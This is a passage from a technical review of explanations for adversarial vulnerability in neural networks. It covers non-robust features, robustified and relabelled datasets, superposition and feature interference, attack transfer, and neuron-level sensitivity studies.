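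Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, extended the idea to a two-layer convolutional network. In their artificial images, a few patches carry a strong pattern, like the ears in a picture of a cat, while many others carry a weak pattern that looks like noise. They proved that ordinary training mainly learns the weak patterns, and an attacker can then replace these with the weak patterns of another class. Adversarial training helps the network learn the strong patterns and suppresses its learning of the weak ones.

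The proof requires very many weak patches. The network's units respond to weak signals in proportion to the cube of their strength, so one patch with a pattern ten times as strong counts for as much as a thousand weak patches. In that case, the weak patches must outnumber the strong ones by far more than a thousand to one. Real photographs may not meet this condition, although Li and Li report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs agree with their theory.

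### Filtering fragile patterns out of the training images

Whether real photographs contain useful fragile patterns is a question for experiment. Nobody can list these patterns and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They reasoned that such a network relies mostly on robust features, and built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the features this network used:

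1. Take a training image, say of a frog, and record the outputs of the robust network's penultimate layer.
2. Choose another training image at random, whatever its label. Suppose it shows a truck.
3. Change the truck's pixels by gradient descent until the penultimate layer's outputs are as close as possible to those for the frog.
4. Give the resulting image the label "frog", and repeat the procedure for every image in the training set.

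Patterns that the robust network ignores mostly stay as they were in the starting image of a truck. That image was chosen at random, without regard to the label, so these patterns don't help predict "frog". Only the features that the robust network uses should still help.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. The budgets in the table are measured in the 2-norm.

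| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control showed that images made this way do not always have this effect. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. The results were the same for networks of a different design from the filter, so it is unlikely that the images simply encoded the filter's weights. Because the training method was ordinary throughout, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the data and that no single part of the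 training procedure explains it.

The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the test photographs are not robustified. At ε = 0.25, one network trained on a robustified set scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with max-norm attacks and found a more serious limitation. At 3/255, the network trained on robustified images scored 42.2%, against 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%, so the first network had almost no robustness to the larger attack.

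To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on robustified images as the filter for another dataset. The new images looked more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one, which suggests that the network was using fragile patterns again. They propose that a robust feature can be a combination of many useful fragile ones. An image that preserves the robust feature would then also preserve some of the fragile ones, which ordinary training can pick up again. The robustified set shows that training images affect robustness, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

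### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a network can learn to classify photographs from fragile patterns alone. They started with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a small change that made the network classify the image as that class. They saved the altered image with the target as its label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat".

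A second network was trained on these images in the ordinary way, without the correct labels, and then tested on unaltered photographs with their true labels. If adversarial perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the second would learn those quirks and fail the test, because they would not help to classify real photographs.

In one version of the training set, the target for each image was random. In the other, every class took the label of the next class in the list, and the last took the label of the first. Besides CIFAR-10, the experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

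| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set has the same number of photographs from each of the 203 original ImageNet classes, because 118 of them are dogs. However, training on either relabelled set would not encourage that strategy, because random targets are spread evenly over all nine classes and the permutation gives dog photographs a different label.

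The artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs shows how learning from apparently wrong labels can work. If we shift the weak inputs of every example by 0.06 against its label and then reverse the label, the weak inputs have exactly the distribution that belongs to the new label, but the first input contradicts the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for this training set would rely on the weak inputs and treat the first input as evidence for the opposite label. It would still be right on about 99.4% of clean examples, because the weak inputs usually outweigh the misused first input.

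The permuted set is the stricter test because robust features can slightly help a network that learns from random targets. Replying to a comment on the paper, Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" start at +1 and half at −1, so their average is 0. The attack moves all of them towards "cat", which raises the average to +0.1. Higher values of the feature now weakly predict the new label "cat", even though the attack is too small to change the feature's sign on any image.

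With permuted targets, every image labelled "cat" is really a dog. The attack only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9, so a network that learns from it will associate dogs with the label "cat" and do worse on the test photographs. Any success on the test must come from features that the attack reversed.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features could help in each case. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the test photographs after training with random targets, but only 6.81% with permuted targets, which is worse than guessing. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since robust features from a deep network might help more. Robust features may account for a substantial part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%.

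Ilyas and colleagues also compared the influence of the perturbations with that of the images' visible content. The network trained on permuted targets agreed with the true labels of the test photographs 43.7% of the time and with the permuted labels 16.2% of the time. It would have favoured the permuted labels if it had relied mainly on visible content, so the perturbations had more influence. When an adversarially trained network made the perturbations instead, the network trained on the resulting images relied mainly on visible content, agreeing with the true labels only 5.8% of the time and with the permuted labels 65.5% of the time.

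Later results support the basic finding. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with permuted ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, adversarial perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them, and that its predictions match those of a network trained on clean, correctly labeled images.

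Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. Accuracy was 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. They didn't test permuted targets, so robust features may have contributed to these scores.

In their other measurements, an ordinary network scored 88.55% on the tissue images, while an adversarially trained one, which relies less on fragile patterns, scored 76.08%. After changes such as blurring, added noise and image compression, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The fragile patterns were real evidence in the original images but much less reliable once the images changed, even without an attacker.

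The experiments support the claim that standard attacks change features that help to classify ordinary photographs, so correcting a network's defects would not be enough to make it robust. They do not show that every adversarial example uses real patterns. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same group wrote that adversarial examples can also come from defects such as overfitting, and that the dataset need not be the only cause. The theorems on random, untrained networks also support this view.

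### Transfer between architectures

If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, an attack on one should often work on another. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues devised, any accurate classifier has to use the weak inputs, even if it learned from a different sample of the data, so shifting them all against the label will fool it too. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this transfer to similar weights. On the non-robust features account, the weights are similar because every large sample of the data contains the same weak correlations.

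Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the permuted CIFAR-10 set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They trained networks of five architectures on it and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They then measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. Architectures that learned more from the permuted set were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

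This matches the prediction, because an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's fragile patterns should learn similar ones from ordinary photographs. But a comparison of five architectures can't establish the cause. Some may process images more like ResNet-50 does, which could both help them learn from the perturbations and make attacks transfer to them more easily.

### Two distances that disagree

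The same paper contains a theory of when a useful feature is fragile. In this theory, the data form two normally distributed clouds of points, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ. The clouds have the same shape, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The classifier estimates the clouds' centres and shape, then assigns a new point to the class under which that point is more likely.

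This gives the data a natural measure of distance, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in standard deviations. The attacker's budget uses the 2-norm, under which a change of 0.2 has the same size in every direction. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in one direction and 0.02 in another, a change of 0.2 is 0.4 standard deviations in the first direction and 10 in the second.

Suppose the centres are at +1 and −1 in the wide direction and at +0.1 and −0.1 in the narrow one. The classifier gives each direction a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, which is 1/0.25 = 4 for the wide direction and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for the narrow one. A point at the positive centre scores 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. If an attacker moves it by 0.2 in the narrow direction, from +0.1 to −0.1, the score falls to 4 − 25 = −21 and the classifier gets it wrong. The same move in the wide direction would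 lower the score by only 0.8. The narrow direction is a non-robust feature because it separates the classes extremely well, but an attacker needs only a small change to cross the gap.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version for an attacker who pays a penalty for larger changes instead of obeying a fixed budget. If v₁ to v_d are the variances in the d directions and C sets the size of the penalty, the attack raises the loss by

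Σ (1 + 1/(C · vᵢ − 1))² − d

where C must be large enough that C · vᵢ exceeds 1 in every direction. With two directions, C = 4 and a variance of 1 in each, the increase is about 1.56. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, the total variance is the same but the increase is 3.44. For any fixed total, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the data's natural distance then agrees with the attacker's up to a constant factor. The formula measures how badly the attacked points fit the learned clouds, and doesn't directly give the share of wrong answers.

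In this theory, adversarial training learns the same centres as ordinary training but a rounder shape for the clouds. The classifier treats narrow directions as if they were wider, so it gives them less weight. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case over possible centres, this aligns the input gradient more closely with the line joining the centres of the two classes. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar in real images, where the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise and those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features.

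Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, although it does in the task with 10,000 weak inputs. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces another that is equally accurate on clean data and relies on a fragile feature. Nothing in the training data makes the robust classifier a better fit, because the limit on the attacker's changes comes from people's judgement of which pictures look alike.

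The theory attributes vulnerability to how the data relate to the attacker's norm, and treats the network only as a way to estimate the clouds. But a real network also has to represent many features with a limited number of neurons, and how it does this could be a separate source of fragility.

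## The interference account: features that share directions disturb one another

Networks often represent more properties of their inputs in a layer than the layer has neurons. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 outputs. On the interference account, this crowding makes a network fragile because changing one internal feature slightly changes the readings of many others.

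A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular feature directions. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by letting some of their directions overlap. The overlaps can be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also do little harm as long as the features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs. A photograph shows only a few of the thousands of things a network can recognise, so most overlapping features are rarely active together.

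*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

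### How small overlaps add up

Suppose each internal feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of the activations with vⱼ, which gives

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

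Suppose a layer represents 401 features in about 200 dimensions, one of the features is "wheel", and the network has learned a negative bias that removes any wheel reading below 0.3. If the directions spread out evenly, the wheel direction typically overlaps with each of the other 400 by about 0.05, positively in half of the cases and negatively in the rest. A photograph without wheels might fully activate ten other features. Their contributions of +0.05 or −0.05 partly cancel, so the total is typically about √10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16, which the bias removes.

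An attacker instead raises the 200 features with positive overlaps by 0.04 each. Each increase adds 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 to the wheel reading, less than 1% of the threshold, but together they add 0.4, and the network responds as it would to a wheel. Raising 200 randomly chosen features by the same amount would typically change the reading by about 0.03.

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, with internal features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the error can grow from layer to layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next and can cause further interference there. Training sets the learned biases to suppress the interference that ordinary inputs produce, so they offer little protection against an attacker, who can activate features in combinations that ordinary inputs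 never contain.

### The first toy experiments

Elhage and colleagues tested the link to adversarial examples in a model whose inputs are already features. It compresses a list of feature values x into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction, so the entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and only that feature's own input affects its reading. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, s, −s, s, …), where s is a small overlap, and an attacker can change the reading through other features' inputs.

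If 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the squares of the entries in each row add up to 100/20 = 5. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, an attacker's perturbation of fixed 2-norm can then shift a feature's reading √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far as it could without superposition.

In the experiment, the attacker could change an input by at most a tenth of the average input's 2-norm. Ordinary gradient attacks worked poorly when features were very sparse, because most ReLUs output zero and so gave no gradient. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the overlaps and kept the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its original level. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions.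 More training data would not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best solution to this task even with unlimited data.

Their measure works because each feature the model learns has a direction of length close to 1, so the sum of squares roughly counts the features. It doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but leaves every classification unchanged. In the toy model, by contrast, doubling the weights would ruin the reconstruction, because the same weights are used to compress and to reconstruct. The experiment also found only a correlation, which is a harder objection to answer. A network that represents more features may be easier to attack because it gives the attacker more features to exploit, whatever the angles between them.

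Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since good explanations exist that don't involve it. But they listed what would follow if it were a major cause. Robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to represent fewer features, and they would probably be easier to interpret. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks if correlations in the data led different networks to arrange their features similarly.

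### Changing superposition and robustness separately

Gorton and Lewis extended the toy experiments by changing superposition to see how it affected robustness, then changing robustness to see how it affected superposition. Their models had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They couldn't set the amount of superposition directly, so they controlled it through sparsity, training 30 models on data that ranged from each feature being present in every input to each being present in a tenth of them. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and generally to greater vulnerability. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

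A more conventional one-step gradient attack gave the same overall trend, except for a clear dip in vulnerability when the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along each dimension. Gorton and Lewis leave the dip for further study, but the geometry may explain it. In an antipodal pair, each feature overlaps only with the other, and the overlap is negative. Activating one feature pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the attacker can't use the overlap to create a false reading.

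Gorton and Lewis also ran the reverse experiment, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones and were less vulnerable. This comparison is more convincing than the first because both models use the same underlying data. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too, but needed attacks of 80% of the input's 2-norm to remove superposition completely.

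The robust models were often even harder to attack than you would predict from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlap between features matters as well as the total amount of overlap, which would also fit the dip at antipodal pairs.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody has a full list of its features or a way to adjust its superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. They trained autoencoders on four versions of ResNet18, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially against perturbations with 2-norms of up to 1, 3 and 5. At each limit of 8, 16 or 32 active features, the autoencoders rebuilt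 the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this result except that adversarial training reduces superposition. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in a photograph. Its activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild, whatever the angles between its features.

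Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that responded to clean and attacked photographs. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But FGSM raised it only to 128. They suggest that PGD is better at exploiting interference that accumulates through the layers. An autoencoder trained on clean photographs may also describe attacked ones poorly, so some of the extra features could be errors of the autoencoder.

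Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and take seriously the possibility that it is the main one. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks without a way to change superposition while holding everything else fixed.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a classification task in which they could calculate both the correct label and the best attack. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses this evidence into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. After an attack, the experimenters can add up the evidence again to check that the correct label hasn't changed. With photographs, experimenters have to assume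 that a small perturbation leaves the label intact.

Let W be the matrix that compresses the inputs, and let w_s and w_t be the directions the network uses to read the correct class s and the attacker's target class t. The 2-norm perturbation that most increases the target's score relative to the correct one is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference w_t − w_s. Evidence for a third class also changes, unless its direction is at right angles to that difference.

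Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0), class 2 at (0, 1) and class 3 at (0.71, −0.71), and uses the same directions to read the scores. If the evidence is 0.40 for class 1, 0.50 for class 2 and 0.02 for class 3, the scores are about 0.41, 0.49 and −0.05, so the network correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0.02 to 0.10 and changes nothing else, the scores become about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03. The network now chooses class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

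The effect depends on the arrangement as well as the amount of compression. If class 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71) instead, extra evidence for it would raise the other two classes' scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues use the same two arrangements to argue that knowing how many dimensions a network has is not enough to predict an attack.

They then ran PGD on trained networks and compared the perturbations with the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0.00. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the match would be close even without superposition. Superposition explains why this gradient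 involves so many unrelated inputs.

Removing the compression is a stronger test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to one another. The 1,000 attempted attacks on these networks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct label.

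Robustness fell quickly as compression increased. Networks with two hidden dimensions classified 98.7% of attacked inputs correctly when there were two classes, 75.8% with four and 11.1% with eight. Adding classes could make the task easier to attack for other reasons, such as smaller gaps between the leading classes' scores, but that can't explain most of the drop, because networks with ten classes and five dimensions still classified 87.2% correctly.

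This task unusually favours a network without compression, because the correct rule is linear and such a network can learn it almost exactly. A network that follows the correct rule has no adversarial examples by definition. No one knows an exact rule for recognising a frog in a photograph, so removing superposition from an image classifier would not guarantee the same robustness.

### Why some attacks transfer

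Overlaps may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks' feature directions differ only by a rotation, the networks have the same overlaps and therefore the same best attacks. To explain why separately trained networks would have similar overlaps, Stevinson and colleagues proposed that networks avoid overlap between features that often occur together, since those would interfere most often. Correlations in the data would then limit the possible arrangements.

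The experiment tested this with three versions of the data. When features occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, this fixed the arrangement almost completely, and 98% transferred. For networks with six classes and two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the three versions.

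Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to networks learning similar weights from the same task. In the version with independent features, the networks learned the same task accurately but attacks rarely transferred between them, so a shared task is not enough. This result is easier to reconcile with the non-robust features account, which, like the interference account, traces transfer to correlations in the data. In the non-robust features account, the networks share fragile patterns that predict the label, while in the interference account they share similar angles between their internal features.

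### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

An image classifier has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and its class scores, so the formula for the toy network does not apply exactly. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image, and narrowed the layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down, according to the input gradients, with how much that class's direction overlapped with the difference between the target and original class directions. They left out the target and original classes, which would have matched automatically.

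The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attacks used a max-norm budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the two lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

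With only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the side effects of an attack very well. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33, with clean accuracy of at least 94.5% throughout, so the trend doesn't depend on the narrow networks being poor classifiers. Part of the trend is probably due to simple geometry. In two dimensions, any change that favours the target over the original class has to point within 90 degrees of the difference between their directions, which leaves little room for the side effects to vary.

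The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with interference as the main cause. Average overlap between the classes fell by four fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. The attacks reduced accuracy by about 80% of its clean value in the narrowest network and 85% in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues read the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity, since the networks with narrow layers also did worse on blurred or noisy images. But reducing overlap in this layer also appears to have done almost nothing to stop the attacks. Superposition in earlier layers could still have contributed.

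Classes can also overlap in a network without a deliberately narrow layer. Weight decay tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that ordinary training choices could add to a network's vulnerability, although the correlation measures the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed.

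Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and they expect superposition to matter most where a network is short of capacity. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked supports the claim that superposition is not necessary. It computes a single score, so no other internal features can interfere with that score, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time.

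### What adversarial training removes

If adversarial training reduces superposition, it may do so by making a network represent fewer features, and the non-robust features account suggests which ones the network would drop. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in a toy model with the same 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the first experiments, where all the features were alike, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models did and tended to keep those closest to an antipodal arrangement.

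Elimadi then multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stood in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while an ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. This suggests that fragile data features take up room in a network as internal features and that adversarial training frees that room by removing them, which links the two accounts.

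However, the design of the experiment made this outcome likely. The model minimises squared error, so a strong feature, with values 30 times as large, matters about 900 times as much as a weak one. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's 2-norm, or roughly 1 at the highest sparsity, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could easily overwhelm every weak feature, and the model lost little by ignoring them. The task also has no labels, so the weak features are not useful for classification in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi describes them as an approximation and names real networks as the next step.

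In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) later asked whether fewer features in a language model also mean a simpler computation. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens of text, once normally and once with ten-step attacks on the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Both versions chose the right name more than 99% of the time when completing sentences in which the answer is whichever of two names appeared only once.

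A sparse autoencoder rebuilt the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's. At the relevant points in the sentences, 1,196 features were active for the robust model and 1,612 for the ordinary model. Elimadi then looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that can still produce the behaviour when activations from an altered sentence replace those on every other connection. The model has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other blocks. The table gives the size of the smallest tested circuit that recovered each share of the original behaviour, with recovery measured on the same scale as the normalised patch effect.

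| Behaviour recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 connections |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Simpler representations didn't always give smaller circuits. At 70%, the ordinary model needed about half as many connections as the robust one. At 95%, it needed eight times as many, nearly half of all the connections in the model. Most of the ordinary model's behaviour thus depended on a fairly small set of connections, while the rest depended on small contributions from thousands more. Robust models from other training runs, and one trained on different text, also had smaller circuits at 90% and 95%. The study didn't examine the circuits behind adversarial errors, so it doesn't show whether those errors are spread out in the same way.

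### Neurons with one main job

Several studies in late 2026 questioned whether superposition is as common as the interference account suggests. Researchers had often cited neurons that respond to unrelated things as evidence of superposition, such as a well-known neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most such neurons have a more ordinary explanation. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations.

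Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. He attributes this to faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If superposition caused most of the original network's vulnerability, and the new design removed that superposition, the improved network should be much harder to attack. Running the same attack on both networks would help test this.

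Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models contribute to the output, as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some neurons respond to unrelated inputs but make the same contribution each time. One contributes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

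These findings weaken one argument for widespread superposition, but they don't contradict the equation for interference. The equation depends on the angles between directions, and directions can overlap even if each neuron has a single purpose. Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 dimensions, so many of the directions it uses for those scores have to overlap. The findings also concern ordinary inputs, and Cammarata's estimate gives most weight to strong activations. An attacker can use unusual inputs and thousands of weak activations, where small overlaps matter most.

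Even a neuron with one job does not necessarily control a behaviour alone. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse units whose behaviour people can summarise briefly and predict. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

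## The case that particular neurons, channels or layers are responsible

An attacker can change every pixel, but the effect may reach the output through only a few parts of the network. Suppose the weighted sum from the earlier example, with its 150,528 inputs, is computed by one neuron in a larger network, and the final answer depends only on that neuron. Each input would contribute less than a thousandth of a per cent of the error, but restoring the neuron's original value would undo the attack. If real networks have bottlenecks like this, the sum over pixels describes the attack correctly but does not help us repair the network.

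Several groups have looked for such bottlenecks, mostly in convolutional networks. Most of them use "neuron" for a whole channel.

### Neurons that change most under attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measured how far each channel's output moves when an attacked image x′ replaces the clean image x:

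sensitivity = average over images of (sum of |F(x) − F(x′)|) / (number of values in the channel)

Here F(x) is the channel's output, and the sum runs over all its values. They compared this ranking with each channel's contribution to the attacker's target class, using the last layer before the class scores in a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation averaged 0.428 over the ten classes, so the channels whose outputs changed most had a moderate tendency to contribute more to the error.

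Zhang and colleagues then weakened the most sensitive 10% of channels by multiplying their outputs by a factor below 1. At a factor of 0.95, the network was about as accurate on clean images as one with other channels weakened, and it resisted attacks better. At about 0.7, it could no longer classify even clean images, while weakening the same number of other channels did little harm. The network therefore relied heavily on the sensitive channels to classify clean images, as the non-robust features account would predict.

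Switching these channels off was not an option, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between a sensitive channel's outputs on clean and attacked images. Accuracy under a PGD attack of 8/255 rose from 37.4% with adversarial training alone to 39.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.0%. Applying the penalty to all channels gave 37.9% under attack, and applying it to randomly chosen ones gave 35.5%. The choice of channels mattered, but much less than adversarial training itself, which had raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 37.4%.

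### Attacks aimed at one neuron

A neuron can also be dangerous because the output depends heavily on it, even if ordinary attacks hardly move it. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, therefore measured the smallest change to a neuron's output that would change the network's answer. For a neuron that feeds directly into the class scores, this is

Δ = (score of the correct class − score of the other class) / (weight to the other class − weight to the correct class)

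Suppose the correct class leads another class by 6 points, and raising a neuron by 1 adds 2 more points to the other class than to the correct one. The neuron then has to rise by 3 to erase the lead, so Δ is 3. If raising it by 1 added only 0.5 more points, Δ would be 12 and the neuron would be less sensitive.

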